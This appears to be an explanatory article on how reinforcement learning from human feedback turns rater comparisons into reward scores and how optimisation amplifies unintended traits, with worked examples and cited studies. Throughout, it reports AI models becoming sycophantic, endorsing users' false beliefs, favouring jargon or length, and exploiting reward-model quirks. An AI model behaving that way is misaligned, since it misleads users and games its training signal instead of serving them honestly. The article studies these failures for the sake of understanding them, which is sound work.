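# How precisely reinforcement learning from human feedback produces the behaviour its designers intend

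## What reinforcement learning from human feedback does, and what precision means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a score, and further training then makes the first model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The method became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with RLHF. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a formula, such as tact or a helpful tone.

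Designers specify the behaviour they want indirectly. They collect comparisons that they hope reflect it, then fit numerical scores to those comparisons. Either step can make the scores differ from what the designers intended.

### From a pretrained model to a trained policy

Suppose the designers want a model that politely corrects mistakes in users' questions. For example, a user might ask, "Why is the Great Wall of China so easy to see from the Moon?", when in fact nobody can see the wall from there.

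They start with a pretrained model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes the line "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Given the question about the wall, a pretrained model might just produce more questions about walls.

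Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developers collect good example responses, and the model learns to imitate them word by word, with no score involved. The model now answers the question. On one try it replies that no one can see the wall from the Moon, because the wall is long but only a few metres wide (answer A). On another it calls this a great question and explains that the wall stands out because it runs for thousands of kilometres (answer B). The model in training is usually called the policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from this point, called the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 30% of the time and answer B 70%.

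A labeller then reads both answers and chooses one. The prompt, the two answers and the choice form one item of preference data, which usually doesn't include the reason for the choice. A labeller who knows the facts will pick A, while one who doesn't may well prefer B because it is friendlier. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers still often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

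The developers use many thousands of such records to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Suppose most labellers chose well, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. Only the gap between the scores matters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a labeller would prefer A.

Reinforcement learning is the last step. The policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Labellers do not need to read any of these answers. Lambert contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards one particular response, a word at a time. RLHF works on whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

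### The training objective

Left to chase the score alone, the policy could drift a long way from the reference model, so developers add a penalty for drifting. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, with the reference model written as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves, for each prompt $x$,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

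The first term is the expected reward, the average score $r(x,y)$ of the responses $y$ that the policy gives to the prompt $x$. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is the logarithm of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's responses. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This increases the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training favours high scores over closeness to the reference model.

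Many papers use $\beta$ the other way round. Lambert, for example, multiplies the KL term by $\beta$ itself, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which convention each follows.

If the policy could take on any probabilities at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

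Each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Practical algorithms only approximate this. If A and B were the only possible answers to the question about the wall, the share of A, the correct answer, would rise from 30% to 54% with $\beta = 1$, at a KL divergence of 0.12, and to 90% with $\beta = 3$, at a divergence of 0.78. If the labellers had mostly liked the friendly answer and the two scores were swapped, the optimisation would work equally well, but the share of A would fall to 14% with $\beta = 1$ and to 2% with $\beta = 3$.

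The penalty is useful because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those that people compared. To test how far that reliability extends, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, ran reinforcement learning against one and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of the model it was trained against. Even so, Bai and colleagues used only a very small penalty in their main runs, with a coefficient of 0.001 on the KL term ($\beta = 1000$ in the convention above), and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

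### Where the method came from

The method began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. They trained a network to assign rewards that matched the answers, while training an agent on those rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a backflip, which is hard to specify with a hand-written reward.

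OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the recipe to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The training strongly produced the behaviour people were asking for. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

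The preferences a model learns depend on whose feedback it is trained on. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted their model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. The researchers' own judgements matched the crowdworkers' about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, which is a fairly direct measure of the gap between what designers want and what their data record. The gap was slightly smaller for their largest reward model, which agreed with the researchers a little more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because fitting many choices at once averages out individual quirks.

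### Rewards in 2026

A reward signal is any score used in training, and human preferences are now one of several sources for it. Lambert distinguishes preference training, which mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences in the final stage of training its R1 model.

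Other signals fall between these. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, used a model instead of human labellers to judge harmlessness. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) described adding a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to grade a response, have extended reinforcement learning to open-ended work. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, takes a weighted average of the judge's marks on each criterion and adds smaller rewards for format, citations and use of search tools. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Rubrics depend heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap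 Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

These signals go wrong in different ways, so a finding about one may not hold for another. Shapira and colleagues point out that if an automatic check favours bad answers, somebody has specified it wrongly and can in principle repair it. But a reward model that favours bad answers may be working as intended, because it is meant to reproduce the preferences of the people who supplied the data.

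Leading developers also run many rounds of training. Some now train separate specialist models for different domains and merge them into one. Lambert counts nine such specialists for Moonshot's Kimi K3. These practices make it hard to trace a commercial model's behaviour to any one reward, and much of the clearest evidence comes from smaller experiments.

### Four parts of precision

Training a model to correct false beliefs can fail in four ways. First, the model may still go along with the false belief, for example by explaining why the Great Wall of China is so easy to see from the Moon. Second, it may make corrections where they don't belong, such as when a novelist asks for help with a scene in which an astronaut sees the wall from the Moon. Third, it may correct false beliefs where it should but also change in other ways, such as giving answers twice as long on every subject. Fourth,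 it may have learned only to give answers that score well, and so go back to agreeing when the context suggests a grader who prefers agreement.

Training is precise to the extent that it meets four conditions. The intended behaviour appears, it appears in the intended situations and only there, no other trait changes, and the behaviour comes from the intended disposition. A trait is any measurable property of responses, such as length or honesty. A disposition is whatever inside the model makes it behave as it does across situations, including ones it never trained on.

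Success on one part is weak evidence of success on the others. InstructGPT did very well on the first, but reinforcement learning on human preferences also lowered its scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this side effect an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning. Lambert describes a better result from training on automatic checks. The model Tülu 3 kept its abilities across a broad range of other tasks after reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone.

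Disposition is the hardest part to observe. OpenAI's alignment researchers imagine a model that has come to believe, through supervised training on documents, that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python. The model starts to write them. It may be doing so to satisfy the grader, because it has inferred that the user wants them, or simply because the training made them more likely to appear in its output. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers make the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's and check whose the model follows.

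Imprecision about situations takes two opposite forms. In one, a behaviour appears in situations where nobody rewarded it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example, a fondness for goblins that OpenAI traced to a reward signal. Bai and colleagues had the same problem early in their project, when their policies began recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers in the harmlessness data, so the policies had learned what to avoid but very little about how to reply well to a delicate message. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

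Training can also fail to generalise where it should. No set of prompts covers everything users will ask, so designers depend on some generalisation, and InstructGPT generalised a good deal. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet it often followed instructions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. But it could still miss a false premise in a simple instruction in English, even though Ouyang and colleagues had asked their labellers to take truthfulness into account.

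## How human judgements become a single score

Scores like the 1.2 and 0.2 in the Great Wall example come from fitting a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. The same formula can rank sports teams from their match results.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a score, and that the chance of a person choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. For answers $y_A$ and $y_B$ to a prompt $x$,

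$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B))}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a different ending, as Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probing Preference Representations*. Developers take a pretrained network and remove the part that predicts the next word. The network reads the prompt and the response and produces a long list of numbers that represents them. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the score. Training adjusts the weights, and usually the rest of the network too, to make this loss as small as possible on average:

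$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Each comparison raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the wrong choice. A pair that the model already gets right with 95% confidence therefore has little effect. If 100 people compared answers A and B and 73 of them chose A, the loss would be smallest when A's score was higher than B's by $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. In practice a pair often has only a few labels or just one, so the network has to learn patterns that hold across many different prompts.

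### The information in a comparison

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so a set of 50,000 comparisons carries at most about 6 kilobytes, or roughly two pages of plain text. The prompts and answers take up far more space, but only the choices record the labellers' judgement. The choices don't include reasons, so a labeller who picks an answer because it is correct and one who picks it because it is friendly produce the same record.

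Noise further reduces the information in the crowdworkers' choices. In Bai and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If the disagreements were random, each choice would provide only about 0.05 bits of information about what the researchers would have chosen, and 50,000 choices would provide about 300 bytes.

The reward model starts from a pretrained network that already represents many concepts such as accuracy and politeness, so the comparisons only have to select among them. This takes very little information, since 20 bits are enough to pick one item from a list of a million. The comparisons would contain far too little information to teach the model those concepts from scratch.

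Huo and colleagues provide some evidence that a language model already has most of the relevant knowledge before it is trained as a reward model. They froze several networks and trained a simple classifier to predict qualities of a response from each network's internal representation. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that had not been trained as a reward model, the classifier was right about harmlessness 80% of the time and about correctness 69% of the time. With a reward model of the same family and size, the figures were 91% and 73%. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the chat model had already been through preference training.

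So 6 kilobytes may well be enough, provided that the comparisons can separate one concept from another. Often they can't.

### Accuracy or length

Suppose that in every comparison one answer is accurate and the other is not, and that the accurate one is also 100 words longer. Labellers choose it 88% of the time. Now take a very simple reward model that gives $w_a$ points for accuracy and $w_l$ points for every extra 100 words. An 88% preference corresponds to a gap of 2, so all the data require is that

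$$w_a + w_l = 2.$$

Many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the size of the sample, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. If the preferred answer in every comparison is both more accurate and longer, by equal amounts, then a reward function that gives two points for accuracy and none for length fits the data perfectly. So does one that gives none for accuracy and two for length, one for each, or three for accuracy and minus one for length. Collecting another million comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

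Other kinds of comparison would answer the question. The table shows the share of labellers who would be expected to choose the first answer under three of these reward models.

| First answer against second answer | Accuracy only | Length only | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and long against inaccurate and short | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Accurate and short against inaccurate and long | 88% | 12% | 50% |
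| Accurate and long against accurate and short | 50% | 88% | 73% |
| Accurate against inaccurate, same length | 88% | 50% | 73% |

Adding any one of the last three kinds of comparison is enough here. It would also show whether labellers really like longer answers. If they do, a reward for length accurately reflects their taste, whether or not the designers approve. With more features, the designers need more kinds of comparison, because each feature has to vary independently of the others, and they can arrange that only for features they have thought of.

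The scores of real reward models are just as hard to interpret. Huo and colleagues had a widely used reward model score two answers to a question about what mitochondria do. A short, correct answer scored 1.23 and a long, wrong one scored −0.92. The ranking is right, but it could come from a reward for correctness, a penalty for verbosity, or both.

### Target and spoiler features

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the features in a real dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic had made public. They called these two qualities "target" features, because the data was meant to teach them, and listed 17 "spoiler" features that a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone. GPT-4 Turbo read every dialogue and marked each feature as present or absent.

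They then compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One had trained on three other datasets, and the other on those three plus Anthropic's. For each model they fitted the regression

$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t(\tau)+\varepsilon,$$

where $r(t)$ is the score of a dialogue $t$ in pair $i$, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the dialogue has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two dialogues in a pair have in common, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

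Training on Anthropic's data mostly had the intended effect. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, with scores ranging from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, but eloquence still raised scores.

The scores agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier model. On the other 26%, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the labeller had rejected. These included 8% of all pairs on which the earlier model had agreed with the labeller. But some of the labels were probably doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the answers in 73% of all pairs. In the rest, its choice matched the labeller's on 86% of the pairs where both reward models had agreed with the labeller, but on only 34% of those where neither had.

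In a further test, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the data in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the labellers fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a significant effect, raising the odds of a new error by about 12%. This sensitivity is fairly mild, but a regression can control only for features that someone has labelled, and some of the labels changed when a different model assigned them.

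### Biases towards length, formatting, confidence and flattery

A stricter test changes one feature of an answer and keeps the rest the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to exaggerate one of five features at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They then compared reward models' choices with people's on 100 pairs of answers per feature. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%, and lowest for lists, which people also liked.

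The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, labellers chose an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without 54.4% of the time. Yet people liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two answers. Perhaps jargon in the training data tended to come with something else that labellers valued, as length came with accuracy in the example above.

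Bharadwaj and colleagues then added comparisons to separate the features. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added an exaggerated form of it to the rejected answer and kept the same winner. Fine-tuning the reward models on these pairs cut their average disagreement with people to 32.5%, mostly through improvements on vagueness and jargon. For lists and sycophancy, disagreement rose by about four percentage points each. The reward models had not been overrating those two features, and the new comparisons made them score the features too low.

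Corrections for length can overshoot in the same way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models ranked correct answers to school mathematics problems above wrong ones. The correct answers were either about 170 words long or padded to nearly 480. Padding made an older model more accurate but made several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards long answers, less accurate.

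All five models penalised expressions of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones, the opposite of what designers who want honest uncertainty would choose.

To measure flattery, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, including 31% for the model that led a standard leaderboard of reward models. Shapira and colleagues got a similar result with prompts that contained a misconception. They sampled 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On a significant share of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

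Replacing the human labellers with an AI judge does not remove the bias towards sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Google's Gemma, which judged responses guided by Claude's constitution. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight. One remedy was to forbid positive weights for undesirable behaviours.

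Some biases are easy to correct after training. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons in which people had preferred one answer but features of style favoured the other. Five reward models matched the human preference on an average of only 33% of these pairs, ranging from 20% to 51%. Style therefore often outweighs human preference when the two conflict, though a test made up entirely of such conflicts can't show how often reward models go wrong in ordinary use. Changing only the weights of the final layer raised the average to 51%. The networks evidently already contained much of the information needed, but the final layer put too much weight on style.

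Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by deleting a single direction from the network's internal representation. Flattery was harder to remove, because the same method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

### Biases inherited from pretraining

A reward model can learn more from 6 kilobytes of data if it starts from a pretrained network, but it also inherits that network's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. In one pair of models from the same developer, trained on the same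 preference data, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

The pattern held across 27 positive prompts of this kind, with the Llama-based models ranking words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. On 27 negative prompts, which asked for things like "the worst thing ever", the order reversed, which fits the same leanings. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standards. The same split appeared in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models gave to these words before any reward training.

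Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data would remove the gap by training their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even after 100,000, models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others. One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation, but the result makes sense, because training on comparisons that rarely bear on a question is unlikely to change the network's initial answer much.

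### Disagreement among raters

The examples so far have treated labellers as if they shared one set of preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that kept each labeller's judgement. Labellers disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even when pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference were not counted as disagreements. Most disagreements arose from differences in taste or from unclear requests. Differences over how much detail to give contributed to about 40% of them, while mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

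Choosing different raters also changes the labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts and crowdworkers who had judged the same MultiPref pairs. The two experts on a pair gave different verdicts half the time. When the two experts agreed and the two crowdworkers agreed, the groups still picked opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs. Yet a ranking of six language models was the same with either group's labels, because most of the differences cancelled out. A reward model trains on the individual labels, so it may not benefit from this cancelling.

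The scores from standard reward models barely reflect disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between two answers' scores was about as large when raters were divided as when they agreed, even if the model was trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's. On average, one large public reward model gave the answer it scored higher an 84% chance of being preferred when raters agreed on a winner, and 76% when most of them called the pair a tie.

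*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what happens when a single score is fitted to a divided group. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. 80% of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. The other 20% badly need to hear about it. Comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how strongly, so the answer without the grant wins 80% of them and its score is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, higher. If leaving the grant out is worth 1 point to each richer student and mentioning it is worth 10 to each poorer one, mentioning it would do more good, with an average benefit of 2 points per student compared with 0.8 for leaving it out.

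With more than two answers, the scores can go against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count if data is unlimited, every pair is equally likely to be compared and the scores are unrestricted. The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A. If C were left out, A would get the highest score. The scores therefore depend partly on which other answers the developers included.

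Developers can at least record how raters split. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the votes on each pair into a fraction, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. A three-to-one vote becomes a target of 75%, whereas a majority label would be the same as for a unanimous vote. But a single score fitted to that target still can't show whether all four raters were a little unsure or one firmly disagreed.

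## How optimisation moves every trait that goes with the score

A reward model's score combines accuracy with length, friendliness and anything else the network learned from the comparisons. When reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, it also makes their typical traits more common, whether or not the designers wanted them. Shapira and colleagues derived the size of this change for an ideal training process and used the result to explain the growth of sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or sound judgement.

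### The reweighting formula

With the rescaling written out, the exact solution to the training objective at optimisation pressure $\beta$ is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big].$$

$Z(x)$ is the average of the multiplier $e^{\beta r}$ over the reference model's responses.

To see why no policy does better, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective then equals

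$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence between two policies is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$.

### From scores to traits

Let $g(x,y)$ measure any trait of a response. It could be a word count, or it could be 1 for responses that endorse the user's false belief and 0 for the rest. Under the trained policy, the average of $g$ is the reference model's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old average gives the change:

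$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

The covariance is positive if, among the reference model's responses, those with more of the trait tend to have larger multipliers, and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. So the trait grows exactly when the covariance is positive.

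For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance is easy to calculate. If a share $p$ of the reference model's responses have the trait, and the average multiplier is $m_1$ for those responses and $m_0$ for the others, then the share changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

Suppose that 30% of the reference model's answers endorse a user's false belief, the rest correct it, and every endorsement scores 0.2 points higher than the corrections. With $\beta = 5$, optimisation multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $e^{1}$, or about 2.72. The share of endorsements rises by $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1.72 / 1.52$, or about 24 percentage points, to 54%. The table shows how the result depends on the starting share and on $\beta$.

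| Share before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 5% | 13% | 53% |
| 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% | 96% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |

A trait that is nearly absent changes little at first because training multiplies how often it already appears. Multiplying 2% by 2.7 gives only about 5%. In the formula, this comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always behaves one way. Shapira and colleagues point out that this makes a model largely safe from this kind of amplification if it is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

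Continued optimisation can make a rare trait common. As $\beta$ increases, the average of any trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. If the average reward gap between responses with and without the trait stays at 0.2 points, the share $p$ of responses with the trait grows at a rate of $0.2\,p(1-p)$, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. A trait that starts at 2% needs a $\beta$ of about 19 to reach 50%, and about 39 to reach 98%.

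### Traits that earn no points

A trait can spread even if it doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a reward model gives one point for accuracy and nothing for anything else. Half of the reference model's answers are accurate. Headings appear in 60% of the accurate answers and 20% of the inaccurate ones, perhaps because the model learned both accuracy and headings from the more textbook-like text in its pretraining data. With $\beta = 2$, optimisation raises the share of accurate answers from 50% to 88% and the share with headings from 40% to 55%.

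Here the reward model had no bias and the designers got what they wanted, but the style of the answers still changed. The share of answers with headings can't rise above 60%, which is the share among accurate answers. If the reward model gave even a few points for headings, this limit would not apply.

Designers can estimate these changes before doing any reinforcement learning by sampling answers from the reference model, scoring them and checking which traits go with high scores. But the estimate covers only the traits they think to measure, and it can mislead them about the effect of strong optimisation.

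An exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while 95% of endorsements score 0 and the other 5% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually warm and well written. Endorsements average only 0.15 points, so the reward model looks as if it discourages sycophancy. With $\beta = 1$ it does, and the share of endorsements falls from 30% to 24%. With $\beta = 2$ the share rises to 55%, because the few high-scoring endorsements now dominate. Shapira and colleagues proved that the difference in average scores correctly predicts the direction of change when optimisation is weak enough, and they constructed a case in which that direction reverses as optimisation gets stronger. A developer who checks for sycophancy after a short training run might therefore see it fall, then find that a longer run increases it.

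### Best-of-N selection

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$N$ selection, which involves no training. It draws $N$ answers from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ means more optimisation pressure.

The result for best-of-$N$ has the same form as the one for training. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher than $y$. If ties are negligible, best-of-$N$ multiplies the probability of $y$ by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, and the average of a trait changes by

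$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

With $N = 16$, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes nearly 14 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile about 3 times as likely, and the median answer about 2,000 times less likely.

Best-of-$N$ uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of the gaps between them makes no difference. If every endorsement scored even slightly higher than every correction, best-of-16 would return an endorsement whenever at least one of the 16 answers was one. This would happen 99.7% of the time if 30% of the model's answers were endorsements before selection, and 28% of the time if 2% were. Best-of-$N$ can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely, which limits how much it can increase the frequency of a rare trait.

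### How raters' preferences become a gap in the score

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 points means that raters choose the endorsement 55% of the time. A designer looking through the comparisons could easily miss such a slight preference. Yet in the example above, with $\beta = 10$, it was enough to raise the share of answers with endorsements from 30% to 76%. With enough optimisation pressure, the policy gives the preferred kind of answer almost every time, even though raters chose it only 55% of the time.

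Shapira and colleagues define a measure of the raters' bias that determines whether such a gap appears. It uses only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they convert the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability of the opposite choice. The bias is the average of these log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when this bias is positive.

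A few strong judgements against sycophancy can outweigh many mild ones in its favour. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth, where agreement would be dangerous. The log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are +0.20 in each of the nine pairs and −2.94 in the tenth. Their weighted average is −0.11, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

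Real raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the fitted probabilities will contain errors. The theorem then guarantees that the reward model favours agreement only if the bias is large enough compared with the average error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by two percentage points on average, the bias must exceed 0.22. A preference of 55 to 45 falls just short of this, so the theorem no longer guarantees a gap, though there might still be one.

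Collecting data from both sides of a controversy would not necessarily help, because raters can prefer answers that agree with the user, whether the user supports a policy or opposes it. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. Raters may find agreement kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same false belief themselves. If the second reason matters much, they conjecture, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, but they have not tested this.

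### Experiments on agreement and reward

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure. In another, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. The researchers then used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting replies to each prompt.

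The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer, and similar across question sets and reward models.

They then tested whether these gaps predict behaviour. They split the prompts by which kind of reply scored higher on average and ran best-of-$N$ selection with a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Over the full set of prompts, a version trained by reinforcement learning on a learned reward was more sycophantic than the supervised model.

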